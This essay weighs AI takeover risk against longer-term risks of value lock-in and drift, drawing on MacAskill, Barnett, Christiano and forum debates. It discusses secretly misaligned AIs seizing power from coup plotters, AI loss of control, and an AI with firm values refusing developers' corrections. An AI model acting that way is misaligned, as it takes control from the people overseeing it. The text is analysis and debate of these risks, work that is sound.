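Humans can't use AI to preserve their values unless it is aligned with them. Progress on alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also makes it easier for humans to lock in their own values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. It could rely on AI of about human ability, spend a great deal of time and money checking it, and ban more efficient rival AI. The AI's values would only have to be close to the regime's.

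A small group might permanently impose its values by force. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Coups have usually needed soldiers and officials to join in, or at least not to stop them. Someone who controlled an army of obedient machines wouldn't have to persuade anyone, or worry afterwards that the army might turn on them, which is how many dictators have fallen.

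MacAskill expects a dictator to be worse than an average person given the same power, because people who seek such power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator might torture enemies for entertainment, and would have little reason to reconsider their values, since nobody could make them listen to an opposing argument. If rulers could design the next generation to love them, they would not need secret police, so the regime might not look like past dictatorships.

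A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those AIs under control. If the AIs were secretly misaligned, they might keep the country for themselves and rule it by their own values instead of the plotters'.

Values could also become fixed by broad agreement. MacAskill describes how a world government, or a country that dominated all others, could fix them. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, make all military and police AIs answer to that AGI, and store copies of it in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check on them. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military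 AIs were loyal to it. Such a treaty might be very attractive because it would spare both sides the cost of an arms race.

Some arrangements could become permanent without anyone intending them to. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever owns them first may keep them indefinitely. Giving each system to whoever reaches it first would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning the systems would favour the richest.

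A regime would not need every tool at the start, either. MacAskill compares the process to reaching escape velocity, the speed at which a rocket leaves the Earth for good. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for 20 more, then for another 40. After ten steps, it would have been in power for more than 10,000 years. However, if each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be only about 60%, and it would fall towards zero as the steps continued. For power to last indefinitely, the risk of failure has to shrink from one step to the next.

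MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread). He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that would be hard to test. He has a stronger argument against people who think only extinction can have lasting effects. An AI takeover would probably still leave a growing civilisation, run by AIs. Anyone who thinks that outcome is worse for the long run already accepts that two surviving civilisations can be compared, so they can't refuse to compare two human regimes.

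### Locking some things to keep others open

Karnofsky points out that a society that leaves its values open could still lock them in during any later year, whereas a society that has locked them in may never get a chance to undo it. If the risk of lock-in were 1% a century, a society would have less than a 1% chance of still being open after 50,000 years. To do better, it would have to keep reducing the risk, perhaps by permanently forbidding anyone to take over, but that rule would itself be a form of lock-in. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox".

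People who fear that values will drift face the opposite problem. If competition rewards minds that care only about growth, a promise among everyone else to be gentler won't restrain them. Somebody has to prevent such minds from arising or spreading, which is why Bostrom wanted a singleton. But a power that can do that can probably also enforce any other values it likes.

People with any set of values could argue equally well for fixing them while they can, so this argument can't be used to decide which values deserve to last. Most people would hate to see democracy give way to fascism in 200 years because their own generation had been too modest to prevent it, but as MacAskill notes, fascists could say the same about democracy.

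One reason not to fix values for good is that ours may contain mistakes we can't see. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, a generation that designed its successors to share its values would end the process that corrected earlier generations' mistakes.

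People who fixed their values might also lose some control over their lives, even if everything went to plan. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They include setting new goals later, so being unable to change one's goals is a way of losing control. They also say that one group can be in control while another isn't. By this definition, the founders of a permanent regime would have a great deal of control, but their descendants might have hardly any, even if they lived exactly as the founders had hoped.

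### A long reflection

The best-known compromise is to postpone the decision. In a long reflection, humanity would reduce the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is only 0.001 per cent of a billion years. Hanson (2021) complains in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that other suggestions range from centuries to millions of years.

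Hanson thinks a long reflection would bring about the lock-in it is meant to prevent. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small, ordinary choices about work, family or technology add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. A government that prevented such changes for centuries would have to intrude much further into people's lives than one that prevented only nuclear war and pandemics. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

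Several readers of those excerpts accepted that this could happen but still preferred it to extinction or to unrestrained competition among emulations. One added that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people may be better suited to stability than Hanson supposes. Hanson replied that he would choose an unconstrained world of emulations over an eternal reflection. Another reader objected that AGI and emulations would probably arrive long before a reflection lasting centuries reached any conclusions. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that making the world safe involves decisions on matters such as global government, which are the kind of decisions that are supposed to wait for the reflection.

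The reflection might also produce worse thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war and commerce have punished societies and firms that ignored reality. Without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, so they may put their effort into moral arguments for why they deserve more. Japan shut out most of the world for two centuries, and the essay's author knows of no great advance it produced in that time. Letting people move to whichever society they preferred would provide some evidence about which was best. But MacAskill also suggests that the world might have to cap each country's population so that none could conquer the rest, which could stop people from moving to the most popular places.

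I find Hanson's objection more serious, because a society that was merely thinking badly could still recover. A shorter pause on a few decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, would require much less power to enforce. Hanson accepts that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Wei Dai has a different objection, that the long reflection makes lack of time sound like humanity's main problem. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai lists other problems, including a poor grasp of philosophy, overconfidence, a preoccupation with status, and a weakness for flattery and plausible arguments. Dai hopes that the slow progress of past centuries can continue if nobody gets the power to derail it permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed a long reflection in his book *The Precipice*, replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. But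 Dai doubts that humanity can make itself safe first and reflect afterwards, because these flaws could lead it astray during the reflection. For example, overconfident people might end the process too early.

### Fixing the procedure

A society could fix the way its values change rather than the values themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AIs could then protect the voting process for a million years without favoring any side.

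No procedure is neutral. Giving each mind one vote seems fair while everyone is human, but once minds can be copied, it gives power to whoever makes the most copies. Letting only biological humans vote would exclude every digital person. Allowing later generations to amend such rules lets values drift, while forbidding amendments makes the founders' blind spots permanent.

Reflection is even harder to specify than voting. A commenter on Dai's post argued that two slightly different versions of the same process could reach strongly opposed conclusions. For example, someone who studied Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might interpret the second in terms of the first, and become a different person from someone who read them in the other order. Another participant was less troubled by this, because he thought there may be no correct answer for the process to miss, and that people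 partly create their values by choosing how to reflect. That view is reasonable for one person making choices about their own life, but less reassuring when a few people choose the process for everybody who will ever live.

The first commenter preferred to start with changes that almost nobody thinks are wrong, such as ending poverty, and to avoid pursuing any set of values to its limit. They also floated a permanent limit on how far society could depart from the values of 2026, reasoning that if nearly everyone came to want something that people today would hate, a harmful ideology might have taken over. But they admitted that this idea needs work, because past civilisations that followed it would probably have required wives to obey their husbands forever.

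## Should AI risk come first?

Most ways of permanently setting the future's values depend on advanced AI, so whoever controls that AI will strongly influence which other futures happen. A misaligned AI that took over would have no particular reason to let people upload themselves or redesign their children. An aligned AI could help people do both, or help them enforce a ban. People therefore need AI to be aligned whether they hope for a society of uploaded minds or fear one.

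AI is also closer. Nobody has uploaded even a fly, and children with edited genes would not be working adults until the late 2040s at the earliest, but AI companies already sell systems that do skilled work. If two dangers are equally large and one will arrive first, it makes sense to start with that one. If people survive it, they can work on the other, perhaps with AI's help.

A takeover could also kill people who are alive today, whereas a slow change in values lets each generation live out its life. People who dislike where their culture is heading usually have decades to argue, vote or move away, but a takeover might be over before most people know about it.

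The case for putting AI risk first depends more on how soon AI will arrive than on the fact that an AI catastrophe would be irreversible, because other post-human futures could be irreversible too. Bostrom thought that competition between post-human minds might be impossible to stop once it started, so a society could pass the point of no return while everyone was still comfortable.

### Christiano's warning

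Paul Christiano, who had asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a world where AI systems "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

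The following week, in an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution while improving themselves.

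Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a company slowed down for safety while its security was weak, somebody could steal its methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects developing that protection to take at least several months and possibly a year. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

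His change of mind is some evidence. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe. He changed his view partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Such results are good evidence that AI is becoming very capable, but much weaker evidence about whether it would try to take over, so the 10% is largely a personal judgement.

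Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Christiano mainly about speed. In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says the disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs use a fixed stock of computer chips more and more efficiently to improve AI, until ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks it is too early for a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He expects that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their estimates were not hugely far apart and that, on either one, the world needs a better plan.

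Other critics say that the AI they use doesn't match what is being described. One reader told Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, that he used AI at work every day and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026) agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack some basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness.

These criticisms are better arguments against panic than against putting AI first. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, which is still early compared with emulation, which emulation researchers expect within decades. But if Erdil is right, there are probably about 14 years to study several futures at once, and it would be a mistake to drop everything else as if AI were already an emergency.

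### A loss that is only postponed

A more fundamental objection to putting AI risk first came up in a discussion of another topic. In the LessWrong post *Saying the quiet part out loud*, the writer wanted AGI delayed as long as possible to allow time for safety, but not so long that they and those close to them would die and miss the chance to live indefinitely. One reader replied that AI timelines were already so short that making AI safer would probably help the writer more than making it arrive sooner. Another said that one person's life expectancy should not decide the matter when all future generations were at stake.

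Matthew Barnett, who has also defended the moral worth of unaligned AIs, questioned whether those generations were at stake. People who say AI risk threatens more than 10⁵⁰ future lives usually assume that some set of values will be locked in and that people who hold them will then settle the universe. Barnett thought this assumption had seemed more plausible when people expected a single AI with permanently fixed goals to take over the world. Without lock-in, values will keep changing even after researchers solve the alignment problem. Beings who don't share our values will then settle the stars anyway, and alignment will only have delayed them.

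Barnett still considered alignment important, but he thought its value would become comparable to that of other good things, such as curing ageing for people alive now. This matters in practice because delaying AI to make it safer might also delay such a cure, and billions of people could die in the meantime.

One reader compared Barnett's argument to telling a ten-year-old who is about to be hit by a car that her life isn't really at stake, since she will be a different person in 20 years. Barnett answered that this analogy assumes the later change is mild, whereas he was comparing one very bad outcome with another. He thought a better analogy would be a 90-year-old who is likely to die within a few years anyway.

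Another reader didn't see how values could drift "against the will of one or more nearby gpu clusters", because whoever controlled the most powerful computers would step in. Barnett replied that values drift almost anywhere that minds vary and some do better than others. The controllers could stop the drift, but only if their own values stayed the same and they had no serious rivals, which would be lock-in.

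In what seems the best reply, a third reader argued that if drift really is so powerful, it is a second catastrophe that people must prevent, and the enormous loss is still there to be avoided. Barnett agreed that someone would have to solve drift, but he knew of no good solution and feared that a permanent global regime strict enough to stop it might be worse than the drift. Even so, postponing a loss is useful if people can spend the extra time looking for a way to avoid it, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

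Barnett's argument also requires the later loss to be almost certain. If good values had only one chance in a thousand of lasting, the expected number of lives at stake would fall from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁴⁷, and reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth 10⁴⁵ lives. So for someone who accepts such large numbers, alignment would still matter far more than an ordinary good cause. But the chance of drift could make preventing it more valuable than work on AI.

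### Two losses in a row

A simple model, with invented probabilities, illustrates how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the chance that AI destroys the long-run value of the future, and *q* the chance that something else destroys it later if AI does not. The expected value of the future, as a fraction of what it could be, is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.7, this is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

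| Change | Value of the future | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | – |
| *p* falls by one point | 0.243 | +0.003 |
| *q* falls by one point | 0.248 | +0.008 |
| *p* falls by one point, *q* falls by half a point | 0.247 | +0.007 |
| *p* falls by one point, *q* rises by 0.4 of a point | 0.2398 | −0.0002 |

Reducing the later risk by one percentage point is worth nearly three times as much as reducing the AI risk by one point. In this model, a one-point reduction in the larger risk is always worth more. Saving the world from AI does little good if the world will probably be ruined afterwards, while reducing the later risk helps in the 80% of cases where AI goes well.

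Reducing the risk from AI by a point is worth no more when that risk is higher. If *p* were 0.5, in line with Christiano's coin flip, a point off *p* would still add 0.003. A point off *q* would add 0.005 instead of 0.008, because there would be fewer good outcomes for it to improve. In practice, a higher *p* may still strengthen the case for AI work, since a large risk that nobody has done much about is often easier to reduce than a small one.

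The ranking depends at least as much on how much a given amount of work can reduce *p* and *q*. With these figures, AI should come first if a year of someone's work would reduce *p* more than about 2.7 times as much as it would reduce *q*. That seems quite possible, because researchers can test today's AI systems and governments can regulate the companies that make them, while nobody knows how to influence what a society of emulations will value in a thousand years. But over a thousand people already work on AI safety and very few study the later risks, so the first good ideas about those risks may be easy to find.

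The two risks are also connected. Aligned AI might help people understand their values, keep agreements and notice when competition starts to erode what they care about. If work that took one point off *p* also took half a point off *q*, it would be worth almost as much as a full point off *q*. But aligned AI can also make it easier for a small group to take permanent control, so it matters whom the AI would obey. If the work instead raised *q* by 0.4 of a point, it would do slightly more harm than good in the long run.

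The lives of people alive today don't depend on *q*. If a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average, even if every human value vanished a thousand years later. Someone who fully agrees with Barnett about the distant future could still put AI first for this reason, but would also have to count the people who might die waiting for medicine that AI could provide.

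The model assigns no value to the time between the two losses, though a civilisation that flourished for ten million years before its values decayed would hardly have been a failure. It also treats zero as the worst outcome, so it doesn't help people who fear a future full of suffering.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill uses much the same model to argue that people who care about the long run have focused too much on avoiding catastrophe. In *The basic case for better futures* (2025), he and Trammell multiply Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. A misaligned AI takeover counts as a failure to survive.

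Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example that MacAskill says is close to his own views. In the example, the chance of surviving is 80%, and the future after that is worth 10% of the best one we could feasibly reach. Removing every threat to survival would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising their value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

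The figure of 36 can mislead because it compares solving each problem completely, which nobody is going to do. In this example, one percentage point more flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point more survival. The figure rises from 8 to 36 because there are 90 points of flourishing left to gain and only 20 of survival. If later points are as hard to gain as earlier ones, the relevant comparison is eight to one. The 10% estimate is also very uncertain, since it depends on the demanding standard of *No Easy Eutopia*.

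MacAskill adds that worlds that would have destroyed themselves without our help are probably worse coordinated than most, and so more likely to go wrong later. In the model above, if *q* were 0.8 in those worlds instead of 0.7, lowering *p* by one percentage point would be worth 0.002 instead of 0.003.

He also expects flourishing to be more neglected. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe that might kill their family, but few people would notice that a pleasant future had fallen far short of what was possible. He acknowledges that his case is weakest on whether anyone can do much to promote flourishing, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark" of priority, and he isn't confident that work on flourishing should come first.

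### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, a few months before MacAskill's series came out, members of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating a similar choice. Tremlett (2025), who ran the *Discussion Thread*, asked whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing our chance of extinction or improving the futures in which we survive.

Members voted by placing themselves on a scale between agreement and disagreement. *Best of*, a round-up of the week, shows the final vote as a picture and gives no totals in its text. Totals would be hard to interpret anyway, because people understood the question differently. The rules defined "we" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and survived would not have caused our extinction. MacAskill pointed out in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that most work on AI safety therefore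 counted as improving the future. Someone whose main aim was to stop a superintelligence from killing all humans should have voted against giving priority to preventing extinction.

Owen Cotton-Barratt did vote that way. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, and that the risk of intelligent life literally ending came mainly from future wars. William Kiely ignored the definition because it departed so far from the ordinary meaning of "extinction", and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. They voted on opposite sides but may have had quite similar worries about AI. Tremlett then suggested counting a takeover as extinction only if the AI had no moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that this built a moral judgement into the question, and that people might never agree on which outcomes counted.

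The participants' comments are more useful than the vote. Several accepted that improving the future might matter more but doubted that anyone could do it. Buck Shlegeris thought it was probably more important and "much less tractable". Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring that there was one. He would probably dislike many visions of the future that would have seemed fine to him if he had lived a century ago, and he knew of no other long-term goal that as many moral views would support.

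Derek Shiller, the philosopher who had argued for making way for better artificial beings, took the other side. He wrote that everybody has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, and that people may be able to influence the decisions that set its course. Another participant objected that nearly every political movement is trying to make the future better. Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AGI is commonplace.

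Some participants rejected the assumption that survival is good. One expected the far future to be bad on average and thought preventing extinction would only increase the harm. Another saw no value in making sure that future beings exist, but thought their welfare should come first if vast numbers of them were going to exist anyway.

One member complained in *jackva's quick takes* that the exercise was strange and possibly harmful. Their reasons were that few projects clearly address only extinction or only other losses, and that a public debate about trading one against the other could put off people outside the movement. The overlap between projects is a good reason not to demand a precise ranking. But someone choosing between testing AI systems and studying the rights of digital minds probably still needs some view of which problem matters more.

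### Does the case for delaying AI depend on species?

People who put AI risk first often want to slow AI development. A common argument for slowing it is Bostrom's claim that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long delay.

Barnett doubts this. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers three moral perspectives and writes that a significant delay for the sake of alignment seems clearly beneficial from only one of them, which gives special weight to preserving the human species. He finds that perspective the least convincing.

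An asteroid that ended human civilisation might leave nobody to build another, and all the value of the future would then be lost. After an AI takeover, there would still be a civilisation, which might settle the galaxy and contain enormous numbers of minds. If those minds could live as well as we do, an impartial utilitarian has no obvious reason to prefer a future run by humans. Each generation already dies and leaves the world to new people. On this view, anyone who thinks an AI takeover is as bad as the asteroid must be giving extra weight to our species.

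A utilitarian could still argue for delay, because AIs might have no conscious experience or might create terrible suffering. The complaint is that people who call for a delay rarely argue for either claim, and that many of them believe AIs probably could be conscious.

One answer is that values matter rather than species. AIs will probably not care about everything we care about, so their future will be worse by our standards. This is a good reason for someone to want a delay, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim to be impartial. Humans also disagree with one another, so it is unclear whose standards "ours" are. A critic might ask whether the argument would be as convincing if it were about North American values instead of human ones.

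A better utilitarian reply, which gives no special weight to humans, is that uncertainty about AIs is a reason to wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human future is worth 1 and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The two are worth the same on average. But if people first find out which kind of AI they have, they can keep control in the bad case and hand it over in the good one, which raises the average to 1.5. A takeover removes this choice, while even a long delay loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale.

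It works only if people would use the time to learn and be willing to give up control if they learned that AIs would do better. Few governments would promise that. The expected value is then closer to 1 than to 1.5, although people might still choose to share the universe with AIs they had come to trust.

The reply also relies on the long run, and the balance is closer for people alive today. About 60 million people die every year, a little under 1% of the population. If superintelligence would soon have saved most of them, then counting only people alive today, a year's delay should reduce the risk of extinction by nearly a percentage point to be worthwhile. Christiano's figures suggest that a well-used year could do that. If his estimate for the next year is right, cutting the risk of takeover by even a tenth would lower it by a full percentage point, although not every takeover would kill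 everyone. The case for an immediate delay is much weaker on Erdil's slower timeline.

A rule like this becomes dangerous if people keep applying it. A society that each year accepted a 1% risk of extinction in the hope of saving roughly 1% of its people would have about a 63% chance of dying out within a century.

### Work that serves both aims

Some projects would reduce both risks, so the choice is less stark than in either model. A participant in the 2025 debate argued that such work has more leverage over the future than work that only makes good futures better.

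Better security at AI companies is a fairly clear example. Christiano wants it so that a company can slow down without its methods being stolen by someone who won't slow down. It would also make it harder for a would-be dictator to steal an AI that obeys whoever holds it. Agreements between countries also have two uses. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty on superintelligence may be necessary. Countries that had learned to check one another's AI could later agree more easily on limits to copying emulations, or on who may claim other stars.

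MacAskill's list of promising areas includes preventing small groups from using AI to concentrate power, and improving the decisions that will shape the world after AGI, such as how to govern space and what rights to give digital beings. Some of these decisions could come within a few years of AGI, so people can't safely postpone them until the takeover risk has passed. But detailed rules for an economy of emulations can probably wait until someone is close to building one.

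He would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions carefully. People who fear AI and people who fear drift could both support this without agreeing on where society should eventually go. Viatopia resembles the long reflection and has the same difficulty, which is that something must keep the options open while people decide.

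The aims can also conflict. MacAskill wants advanced AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, and also to have good values of its own. A purely corrigible AI is less likely to take over, but it might help a dictator do so. An AI with firm values could refuse to join a coup, but it might also refuse to let its developers fix a mistake in those values. Developers worried mainly about the next three years have a reason to favour obedience, while those thinking about the next thousand have more reason to care what the AI would refuse to do.
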